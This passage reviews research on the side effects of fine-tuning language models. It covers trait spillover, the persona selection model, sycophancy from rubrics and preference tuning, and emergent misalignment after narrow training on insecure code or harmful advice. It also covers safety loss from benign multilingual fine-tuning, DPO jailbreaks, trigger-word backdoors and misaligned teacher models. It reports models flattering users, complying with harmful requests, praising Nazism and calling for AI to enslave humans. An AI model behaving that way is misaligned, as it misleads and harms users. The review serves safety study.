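For each correlation, the last column estimates the share of the largest quarter of increases that a developer would find by running only the quarter of tests with the highest forecasts. The estimate assumes that forecasts and effects follow a bivariate normal distribution. Choosing tests at random would find 25%. Even the best predictor would miss more than a third of the largest increases, so it can help a developer decide where to add test questions but cannot justify skipping a safety test.

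A developer planning one run also needs to predict one row of the matrix, and a pooled correlation can overstate how accurate that prediction will be. Predictions based on drift are almost the same whichever trait the developer trains. They show which traits move easily in a given model, but not which side effects are specific to warmth training.

Other models may be the best guide partly because they learned from the same answers. In an earlier experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers to neutral questions and found that its traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers. The correlation was 0.90 when Qwen3-8B wrote them and 0.71 when GPT-4.1 mini did, but it was no better than chance for Nemotron. A developer who tests the training on a small model should therefore use the final dataset rather than a similar one.

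A system prompt takes much less compute because it needs no training. Placing examples in the prompt was less reliable, predicting SFT spillover well in the base model (0.67) but poorly in the instruction-tuned Qwen model (0.16).

For GRPO, the best predictor was again the same training on other models (0.63), but the mirrored measurement came close (0.56). The symmetry of the one-step rule may hold better for GRPO because a GRPO step raises the judge's score for the target trait, which is also what the researchers measured afterwards. An SFT step instead raises the probability of the example answers. DPO trains on the preference margin, so mirrored judge scores may predict its effects poorly too.

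Training as such accounts for only part of the drift the study estimates. In Qwen3.5-9B, care for the user fell by an average of 0.99 across the SFT runs but by only 0.34 after SFT on neutral data. Across the 24 traits, this model's drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the instruction-tuned one. Hunter and colleagues suggest that further fine-tuning undoes some of the character that the developer's earlier training added.

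### A character study that used DPO

The closest evidence for DPO comes from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to take on 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. A larger model wrote the chosen answers while playing the character, and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones without being told to play it. After DPO on these pairs, the researchers used SFT to train the model on 12,000 transcripts it had generated by describing itself and conversing with itself.

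To measure side effects, researchers told the model to adopt one of two traits without saying which it chose, and a judge inferred the choice from the model's answer. They used about 25,000 of these choices to rank roughly 150 traits. The average correlation between different models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after.

This suggests that a trial run on another model could also be useful for DPO. But the figures compare the models' final rankings, while Hunter and colleagues compared changes, so 0.87 and 0.71 are not comparable. The SFT stage may also have contributed to the convergence. Training towards a complete character is also much broader than training on a single preference.

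### Forecasting from the training data alone

Some methods try to predict side effects from the data before any training. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) averages the internal vectors that the training data produces in a model and adds this average to the untuned model's activations while it answers test questions. In one test on Qwen2.5-32B, the method predicted that a hidden preference involving pandas would appear in 23.2% of answers. It appeared in 63.4% after fine-tuning, so the method got the direction right but greatly underestimated the size. On two other models, the method took about a tenth to a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning.

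*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) introduces a benchmark for predicting whether a dataset will make a model broadly misaligned, but tests it only on SFT with 1,000 examples. It also describes work by Bergen and colleagues on predicting the effects of preference data before training, which would be closer to what a DPO developer needs.

### The persona selection model

One theory of why traits move together starts with a language model's initial training, in which it learns to imitate many kinds of character by predicting text from novels, forums and speeches. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that later training mainly selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant that users talk to.

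In its formal statement, *the persona selection model* treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. For a character $c$ and training examples with prompts $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, this amounts to Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid \text{data}) \propto P(c) \prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

Suppose the model initially gives a 90% probability to the Assistant being a candid teacher and 10% to it being a flatterer. Each training answer praises a weak essay, which a flatterer is four times as likely to do as a candid teacher. After three such answers, the odds of a flatterer have risen from 1:9 to 64:9, or about 88%. The model should then flatter users on other subjects too, because it has learned about the Assistant's character, not only about essays.

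Marks and colleagues use this idea to explain a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century. They give the same explanation for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad answers leads to broad misbehaviour. They leave open how much of a model's behaviour the character explains.

The trait study supports part of this theory. Hunter and colleagues looked for groups of traits that rose and fell together across their runs and found the same three groups in all three models. One combines narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Another contrasts agreeableness and care for the user with punitiveness and spite. The third combines honesty and humility with cooperation and rule-based ethics. Together, the three groups explain about half of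 the variation, and they resemble groupings that psychologists find in people.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for four traits from early checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. Adding these directions to the activations of the finished chat model still changed how strongly it showed the traits, so later training had kept the directions. Most of the suppression of the traits occurred at the DPO stage.

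But human psychology is a weak guide to individual side effects. Predictions based on it had a correlation of 0.32 with SFT spillover, rising to 0.41 for the pairs of traits most closely related in people. Based on human psychology, cooperation training should make a model more agreeable and caring, but both traits fell by 0.52. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training for narcissism hardly changed honesty and humility (−0.08). For traits with no clear human counterpart, such as AI self-preservation, the predictions were close to useless.

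Hunter and colleagues also argue that the theory cannot explain why SFT and GRPO have different side effects for the same target. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the two methods trained on different answers and therefore on different evidence about the Assistant's character. SFT used answers mostly written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, while GRPO used the model's own.

A bigger problem for a developer is that many characters could give the same answer. Someone who helps a rival may be kind, obedient or calculating, and the persona theory doesn't predict which of these a model will infer. Claude Opus 5.5 made separate forecasts when told to apply particular theories, including this one. None of these forecasts did clearly better than those made without a theory.

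### Training on a rubric for one value

Tuning a model toward a desirable target can also produce unwanted traits, such as sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim or a user's unjustified opinion of themselves. They did not count agreement with correct claims.

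They used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps on rubrics for single values such as empathy or courtesy. Each of 20 values had one rubric that rewarded it and another that rewarded its opposite, and a further run used a neutral rubric. The researchers tested every model on about 3,300 messages designed to invite agreement:

| Rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value rewarded | 39.88% |
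| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Opposite rewarded | 36.93% |

Rewarding the value gave a higher rate than rewarding its opposite for all 20 values. The largest difference was 5.98 points, for supportiveness. Rewarding the value also raised the rate above the neutral baseline for every value except mentorship. These baseline comparisons all use the same neutral run, but a chance low result in that run is unlikely to explain the pattern, because 19 of the 20 opposite rubrics gave rates below the same baseline.

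The average effects are small. Rewarding the values accounted for about 2 points of the 2.95-point difference between the two kinds of rubric, and rewarding their opposites accounted for about 1 point. The difference rose from 1.07 points at step 250 to 1.66 at step 500 and was still growing when training ended.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues had deliberately chosen values likely to cause sycophancy. They started with 3,602 values and groups of values from real conversations with AI models, and asked a language model to rate how likely each was to encourage sycophancy. For 200 high-scoring candidates, they then asked which of two answers a judge devoted to that value would prefer, and selected mainly from those for which it was most often the sycophantic answer. The rubrics never mentioned sycophancy, but some rewarded behaviour close to it. The social harmony rubric, for example, rewarded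 avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

When the researchers repeated the training with 20 values drawn at random from the same collection, the direction of the effect depended on the value. Rewarding self-expression produced more sycophancy than rewarding its opposite, while rewarding clinical precision or realistic expectations produced less.

The selected values show that a well-meant rubric can make a model more sycophantic if it rewards agreement, but in the random sample, training on a value had no general tendency to do so. The random sample is the better guide to how often sycophancy arises by accident, though an imperfect one, because developers don't choose their values at random. For a companion chatbot, they are more likely to pick supportiveness than clinical precision.

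A developer can check a rubric before training by having the grading model use it to score pairs of answers to mistaken users, where one answer corrects the mistake and the other endorses it. If the endorsement often scores higher, the rubric needs rewriting. This check is more direct than the researchers' selection test, which asked a model to imagine a judge with a given value and did not use the rubric.

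### Sycophancy at each stage of open training pipelines

Preference tuning is often blamed for sycophancy in released models. To test this, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each major training stage in three model families with public checkpoints. They used three benchmarks: SycEval, which measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects; the Perez tests, which measure agreement with the user's stated opinions; and ELEPHANT, which measures excessive reassurance and deference in personal advice.

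| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
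| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in four others. The average change over all nine was +0.3 points. SmolLM3 used a variant of DPO called APO, and the other two models used DPO. OLMo 3's largest rise on the Perez tests came after DPO, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

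Yang and colleagues stress that the SFT models already had at least 92% of the score they reached after preference tuning. This figure understates how much preference tuning sometimes mattered. Tülu 3's Perez score rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of DPO, and DPO contributed 7.2 of those points, more than a third.

The researchers found a similar pattern in the training data. They identified a direction in each model's activations that makes it more sycophantic and measured how strongly the training examples activated it. On average, SFT and preference data activated it to a similar degree in two of the three model families, while preference data activated it more strongly in OLMo 3. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in SFT. Language models that had already gone through preference tuning wrote much of that SFT data, so human preferences may still have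 contributed indirectly.

### Why both sycophancy results can be true

Preference tuning changes a trait only to the extent that the training signal favours answers with more or less of it. If both answers in a DPO pair are equally agreeable, the pair does not directly train the model to be more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three collections of human preferences and found that the share of such ties ranged from 40% of pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF to 70% in Community Alignment.

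Preference pairs whose answers differ in agreeableness partly cancel out. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of all pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, so about 59% of the pairs that differed favoured agreement. In Community Alignment, about 52% did. A rubric that rewards avoiding disagreement favours agreement much more consistently.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same principle applies to models' positions on political questions. Ordinary preference data changed these positions less than SFT did, because the chosen and rejected answers usually took similar positions. When the researchers built pairs whose answers clearly disagreed, preference tuning could change the models' positions, though the size of the change depended on the tuning method. Even with ordinary data, DPO lowered the share of neutral answers on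 abortion, immigration and climate change by 10 to 13 percentage points. By comparison, SFT on one dataset had raised a model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 points.

The two sycophancy results don't conflict in size either. The selected rubrics raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points over the neutral run, and the preference stages that increased sycophancy raised it by 4.2 points on average. The tests differ, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but neither study found that preference tuning was the main source of the final model's sycophancy.

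Narrow preference tuning may resemble the rubric experiment more than the open pipelines. If a developer always chooses the warmer of two answers, and the warmer answer usually agrees with the user, the pairs will consistently reward agreement. The developer can check for this by grading both answers in each pair for agreement and looking separately at prompts where the user is wrong. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Across all prompts, the gap was 8.6 points.

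The tests after training should also include the user information that the deployed model will receive. Across 14 models, placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points, more than twice the difference between the two kinds of rubric.

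## Safety changes after narrow fine-tuning, across topics and languages

Training on harmful examples can have much worse side effects than sycophancy. In a *Nature* paper, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The tuned model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave humans. They call this emergent misalignment. They used SFT, so the result alone does not show what preference tuning would do.

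### The insecure-code experiment

The training set had 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no explanation. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An ordinary GPT-4o graded the answers for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and lower for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

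Three control models did not show similar behaviour. One was trained on secure code and another was trained to comply with harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its training examples had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Since the code was identical, Betley and colleagues suggest that the behaviour depends on the intent the examples imply. Their explanation fits the persona selection model.

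The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a refusal test could have missed the change. Plain questions can also miss it, since asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed unaffected. In another experiment, models learned to continue number sequences that GPT-4o had written after being told to be evil. They gave the most misaligned answers when the test questions had the same layout as the training prompts. Researchers can also train a model to misbehave only when the prompt contains a certain word. Developers should therefore ask off-topic questions both in ordinary language and in the format of the training data.

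Stopping the training early is unlikely to solve the problem. Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B every 10 training steps. After about 40 steps, the probability that models trained on insecure code assigned to misaligned answers began to diverge from that of models trained on secure code. The insecure-code models were still improving at the coding task at that point, so stopping there would also have cut that improvement short.

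### How reliably the effect appears

Other kinds of training data can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues describe later work in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. The content need not even be harmful. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* reports broad misalignment after fine-tuning on statements of unpopular tastes, for example in music and architecture. (The preferences in the title are opinions in the training text, not preference pairs.)

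But many models are much less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. It held up in only 2 of the 12. A few bad examples in a large dataset may also have little effect. In one set of experiments that Betley and colleagues cite, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before misalignment emerged.

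Superficial features of the data can mislead researchers about how lasting the effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but this depended largely on a difference in length between the good and bad answers. After the researchers removed that difference, they could misalign and realign the same models repeatedly. Developers should match the lengths of good and bad answers before testing a repair.

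### Why the general solution wins

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or in general, and both behaviors fit the training data. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why models tend to learn the general version.

They first showed that the narrow version exists. Ordinary fine-tuning did not find it, but a model could learn it when they added a KL penalty for departing from the original model. They could then compare the two solutions. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, $\delta$ the change made by fine-tuning, and $L$ the loss on the narrow training data. The comparison of efficiency asks which solution has the lower value of

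$$L(\theta_0 + \delta) \quad \text{when both changes have the same size } \lVert \delta \rVert$$

The comparison of stability asks how much the loss rises when a perturbation $\varepsilon$ disturbs the solution:

$$L(\theta_0 + \delta + \varepsilon) - L(\theta_0 + \delta)$$

The general solution did better on both. Models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets also converged on the same internal direction for general misalignment, which the researchers could use to control the behaviour.

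A toy model with two weights shows how efficiency affects what a model learns. One weight makes bad advice more likely on every subject and has a feature value of 1. The other does so only in medicine and has a feature value of 0.5. Raising the margin for bad medical advice by 1 would take an increase of 1 in the general weight alone, or 2 in the medical weight alone. Gradient descent from zero moves the weights in proportion to their feature values, so it reaches the target when the general weight is 0.8 and the medical weight is 0.4 (0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1). Only the general weight applies to a financial question, so the margin for bad financial advice rises by 0.8.

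Keeping the update small would not make it narrower. If the update's total size cannot exceed 1, the medical weight alone can raise the medical margin by only 0.5, while the general weight can still raise it by 1. A penalty discourages the general solution only if it covers other subjects. The KL penalty in the objective from which DPO is derived covers only the training prompts.

These results concern harmful behaviour, which may be a special case. Soligo and colleagues found that general misalignment also affects a model's predictions on its initial training text more than narrow misalignment does, so the model may already have had a strong representation of it. It is unclear whether a preference for something like formal German has a general version that is as easy to learn. Expert judgement may not settle such questions, since experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict the original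 result before it became known.

### The task matters more than the topic

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated a prompt's topic from its task by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They used SFT to train models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful answers from one combination at a time, then tested each model on all 12 combinations.

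Misalignment spread more easily to new topics than to new tasks. A model trained to tutor badly in one subject also tended to tutor badly in the others, more so than a model trained on bad critiques. Advice and tutoring strongly affected each other, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. A developer who tunes a model on medical advice should therefore test financial advice as well as medical summaries.

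Part of the difference between tasks comes from the prompts. It is hard to summarise a passage of mathematics in a way that is both harmful and coherent, but easy to answer a question about a risky investment that way. Prompts that a judge had rated as allowing more of these answers produced more misaligned ones. The prompts cannot explain all of the difference, because models trained on different tasks also differed on the same tutoring prompts.

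The researchers found the same pattern in an artificial language with no harmful content. They trained a model from scratch on sequences in which every task had two valid answers, and arbitrarily labelled one of them "misaligned". When they fine-tuned the model on that answer for one task and topic, the effect spread further across topics than across tasks. This suggests that the pattern could apply to harmless preferences too, although the model was tiny and the training was again SFT.

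The spread was also wider for tasks that the small model had learned well, but the comparison covered only six tasks. For the hardest task, the effect on other topics grew from about 7% to 15% when the share of "misaligned" answers in the initial training rose from 32.5% to 100%. For the easiest task, the effect stayed between 15% and 18%.

*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) trained Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B to stop refusing requests about either cybersecurity or safety. The models also refused less in unrelated areas, such as bias, and this effect spread further after the safety training than after the cybersecurity training. Areas were more vulnerable if the models' early layers represented them similarly to the trained area. The study used unlearning, which trains a model to drop a behaviour, so it is not evidence about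 DPO.

### From English to other languages

Emergent misalignment can also spread from one language to others. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* fine-tuned Tiny Aya, Cohere's multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on unsafe English text and tested it in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. Misalignment appeared in all eight languages, but some were affected more than others.

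The languages seemed to share an internal direction associated with misalignment, and the effect was strongest in languages whose representations overlapped most with that direction. Detoxifying a model in English seems to reduce toxicity in other languages in a similar way, through shared toxicity neurons, so the same overlap could spread both improvements and harm.

Overlap that rises with misalignment shows only a correlation, and Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) says only that such directions "may generalize" between languages. Researchers could get stronger evidence by removing the direction from the tuned model and checking whether misalignment falls in every language.

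Comparisons between languages also need a measure of coherence. In the insecure-code experiment, an answer counted as misaligned only if it was coherent. Under that rule, a model that writes poor Yoruba could have a low misalignment rate without being safer in Yoruba. The developer should report both the share of coherent answers and the misalignment rate for each language.

### Harmless training data in nine languages

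A model's safety can change even when nothing in its training data is harmful. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 ordinary prompts with answers and checked that none touched on safety. They translated this set from English into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters in one language at a time, using SFT with LoRA adapters and three random seeds each.

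The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. Native speakers checked the translated requests and rewrote them where necessary. The table shows the percentage of requests that three of the models complied with, before and after one pass through the training data.

| Model | Training language | English requests | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | same test |
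| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | same test |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | same test |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

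Training in Hindi made Llama comply with more harmful requests in English and fewer in Hindi, so testing only one of these languages would have misled a developer about the other. The largest relative increase was in Gemma 3 4B, which complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests after training in Portuguese. Training this model in languages other than English generally made it comply with fewer harmful English requests.

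The training content was the same in every language and unrelated to safety, so these changes are closer to drift than to transfer. Kaplan's control model, which refused somewhat less after SFT on correct medical advice, may be a milder case of drift.

Some of the increase outside English may reflect better language skills, because a model that barely understands a harmful request in Hindi can't help much with it. The scoring is also noisy, because the researchers translated the answers back into English before a classifier judged them. Reviewers found only 74% of the translations from Irish and Tagalog accurate, compared with 94% of those from Portuguese.

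The training settings affected the size of the changes. The main experiments multiplied the adapter's contribution to each layer by $\alpha/r = 8$. At this setting, English training raised Gemma 3 1B's compliance with English requests from 30.2% to 65.5%. With a multiplier of 2, compliance rose only to 44.1%. Among three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, also trained with a multiplier of 2, Llama 3.1 8B became more compliant with English requests and the two Qwen models became less compliant.

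### Why capability scores and internal change did not give a warning

Hawkins and colleagues also ran a shortened version of MMLU on every model and found no consistent relationship between its scores and safety. Across the training languages, higher compliance with harmful requests went with higher MMLU scores in Gemma 3 1B but with lower ones in Llama 3.2 1B. A stable or improved MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests.

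Gemma 3 1B's compliance with harmless requests hardly changed after fine-tuning, so the model had not simply become more willing to answer everything. Qwen3 0.6B complied less with harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which suggests that it had become a worse model rather than a safer one.

One might hope that the size of the internal change would give a warning instead. In each layer, the researchers computed a direction $v$ from harmless to harmful prompts, as Oppong and colleagues did, using 44 prompts of each kind. Fine-tuning changes this direction by

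$$\Delta v = v_{\text{after}} - v_{\text{before}}$$

They reduced this change to two dimensions and measured its length in a layer about 80% of the way through each model. In five of the six models, English training caused the largest shift, yet it often left compliance closest to its original level. In both Llama models, the smallest shifts came with the largest increases in compliance. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, small shifts came with more refusals. These relationships are uncertain because each model had only nine training languages, but their direction differs between models, so a small internal change does not guarantee safety.

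### The same harmful pairs under SFT and DPO

Nearly all of this evidence comes from SFT. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) provide a rare direct comparison with DPO. They created 1,000 pairs of answers in either medicine or finance, one sound and one plausible but harmful, and labelled the harmful answer as chosen. SFT trained on the harmful answers alone, while DPO used both. They tested the models on 799 new pairs covering eight subjects, including law, careers and home repairs. The table shows how often each model assigned the harmful answer a higher probability than the sound one, after adjusting for length.

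| Model | Training subject | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Finance | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medicine | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | Finance | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | Medicine | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% |

DPO shifted this preference more than SFT did in Llama and much less in Qwen. But when the models wrote their own answers to the eight questions from the insecure-code study, the SFT models gave misaligned answers 1.2 to 8% of the time, and the DPO models gave none in 800 answers. If the answers were independent, this would rule out a rate above about 0.4% for the DPO models. They came from only eight questions, so a wider set could still elicit misaligned answers.

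The probabilities of fixed answers and the text that the tuned model writes can indicate different levels of safety, because DPO can make a harmful answer more likely than a sound one while both remain far less likely than what the model would normally write. SFT, by contrast, raises the probability of the harmful answers directly. A developer should therefore check both measures.

The comparison covers two models and one kind of data, which is not enough to conclude that DPO is safe. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues report in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that DPO can weaken a model's safety even when all the pairs are harmless.

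Direct evidence shows that a narrow harmful preference trained with DPO can spread to other subjects, at least in the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments on tasks and topics, or the two multilingual ones, with DPO, so applying their results to DPO is an inference. Assuming that DPO favours the general solution as SFT does is also an inference. The two methods may also differ in their internal effects. In Llama, SFT reduced the angle between the vectors for sound and harmful answers from 19 degrees to 8 or 9, while DPO increased it to between 51 and 56.

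### Reinforcement learning and misaligned teachers

The evidence is stronger for reinforcement learning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained reasoning models with graders that rewarded incorrect answers in narrow areas, such as health advice or code. The models became misaligned in many other areas, and more so as training went on. The effect was stronger in models without safety training. Puri and Prakash also cite work by Jørgenvåg and colleagues in which GRPO with a language model as grader caused more misalignment than SFT on the same number of samples.

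A misaligned teacher can pass on its behaviour without any harmful training text. Askin and colleagues first misaligned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with SFT, then used it to train the original model on harmless prompts. The original model, or student, wrote its own answers, and the teacher only supplied the probability of each token. With student $\pi_s$ and teacher $\pi_T$, training minimised the average over the student's answers $y$ to prompts $x$ of

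$$\log \pi_s(y \mid x) - \log \pi_T(y \mid x)$$

This resembles reinforcement learning with the teacher's log probability as the reward. On tests of medical and sports questions, the student's misalignment rate rose from 6.7% to 67.2%, compared with 83.3% for the teachers. Filtering out misaligned answers before each update did not prevent the effect. When the prompts were mathematics problems, the rate reached only 24.5%. Checking the training text is not enough, so a developer who uses one model to score another's answers should test the scoring model for misalignment.

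### Reward models that learn a narrow preference

Reward models were more vulnerable than language models in Puri and Prakash's experiments. They trained two reward models on the same harmful pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Before training, the Llama-based model never scored the harmful answer higher on the 799 test pairs. After training on medical pairs, it did so in 87.6% of them, and after training on financial pairs, in nearly all of them. Its overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell by only about 5 points, so the reversal had little effect on the general score.

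The control run, which is closer to what an ordinary developer might do, used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was chosen. After this training, the Llama-based model scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of all test pairs and 22.2% of the medical ones. Its average margin in favour of sound advice shrank from 37.1 to 3.0. The smaller margin could be just a change of scale, but the reversed pairs are real changes in ranking. Some may have reversed because the harmful answer was politer.

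Puri and Prakash did not train a language model with these rewards. Even so, a developer who tunes a reward model for tone should retest it on pairs of sound and harmful answers before using it in reinforcement learning.

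## Keeping a targeted change narrow

A developer who wants a narrow change should first check whether it needs training at all. Manev compared training with two alternatives, using questions that can have more than one correct answer. The chess champion Boris Spassky, for example, held both Russian and French citizenship, and a model may favour one answer in English and another in Spanish. The aim was to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The study tried three methods:

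- Prompting told the model to adopt the perspective of a typical person born, raised and living in the country.
- Activation steering added a fixed vector to the model's internal state at one layer. The vector was the average difference between the activations for the other language's preferred answer and those for the English one.
- DPO trained a LoRA adapter with the other language's preferred answer as chosen and the English one as rejected. A second adapter learned from cultural choices instead of facts.

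The target facts were those on which the model's answers differed between languages. Ordinary facts, which needed no correction, tested for side effects. A third test had 50 cultural choices per language, written in English, such as whether to recycle empty plastic bottles at home or return them to the shop for the deposit (the German answer).

| Method | Target facts: share of answers matching the other language | Ordinary facts: signed change in this share | Ordinary facts: absolute change | Cultural choices matching the other country |
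|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | – | – | 32.7% |
| Prompting | 64.9% | +0.33 points | 0.41 points | 86.0% |
| Steering | 64.3% | −2.00 points | 2.03 points | 33.3% |
| DPO on facts | 63.6% | −0.03 points | 0.19 points | 32.7% |
| DPO on cultural choices | 62.0% | +0.04 points | 0.11 points | used for training |

The figures for target facts are averages over three languages and three ways of building the contrast pairs. With about 8 to 25 test subjects per language, the differences between the methods on these facts are weak evidence that one method is better. The methods differ much more in their side effects. DPO disturbed ordinary facts least, while steering disturbed them most, nearly always for the worse. One Bulgarian steering vector made answers worse for 182 ordinary subjects and better for 36.

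DPO on facts left cultural choices at 32.7%, gaining one Spanish question and losing one Bulgarian question. Prompting raised the figure to 86.0%, and Manev considers it the best method overall. It is the best method for a developer who wants the model to take a German point of view in general. For a developer who only wants to change how the model answers certain factual questions, the 53-point shift in cultural choices is a large unwanted side effect, and DPO has the advantage of leaving the overall rate unchanged.

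The cultural test also favours prompting, because the prompt contains an explicit request for a local perspective, while the adapter was trained only on facts. The study tested one model and used very little training data. The cultural adapter had 50 examples per language, which at the stated batch size means at most 20 updates, so the effects of a longer DPO run might spread further. A prompt is still worth testing first, because it needs no training and the developer can remove it at any time.

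### Pairs that differ only in the target behaviour

If training is necessary, the preference pairs are the first thing to get right. DPO can teach the model any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers, including differences the developer never noticed. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, score each pair by how much of its difference is useful:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta_r) - 0.5}{\Delta_e + \Delta_p + 1}$$

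Here $\Delta_r$ is the difference between the two answers' scores from a reward model, $\Delta_e$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and $\Delta_p$ is the absolute difference between their log probabilities under the reference model. Suppose two pairs both have a reward difference of 0.04, which makes the numerator 0.01. If $\Delta_e + \Delta_p$ is 69 for one pair and 699 for the other, the closer pair scores ten times higher.

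Huang and Goyal used DPO to train three small chat models on answers from different sources. Llama 3.2 1B started with a length-adjusted win rate of 14.2% against GPT-4 Turbo. This rose to 22.8% when the model had written both answers itself, and to 20.0% when two other models had written one each and a reward model picked the better. It fell to 10.3% when the researchers always labelled the stronger model's answer as chosen. The chosen answers in that set contained more emojis than the rejected ones, and the tuned model picked up stylistic habits like this.

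Across training sets, the average DCRM score had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate. A developer can use the score to select the best pair from existing answers. For Llama 3.2's own answers, this cut the average edit distance from 434 to 356 and the difference in log probability from 120 to 64, though it also slightly reduced the reward difference. Training on the selected pairs gave better results for this model in every setting. These benchmarks measure general chat quality, so apart from the emojis, they are only indirect evidence about spillover.

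Strict selection also leaves less data. Manev's strictest pairs came only from subjects on which the English and foreign answers had nothing in common, which left about 8 test subjects per language instead of 25. The loosest set included pairs whose preferred and rejected answers were the same. Such pairs have no effect on the weights because their margin under the DPO loss is always zero, although Manev suggests that they sent contradictory signals to the optimizer.

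### Counterexamples that mark the boundary

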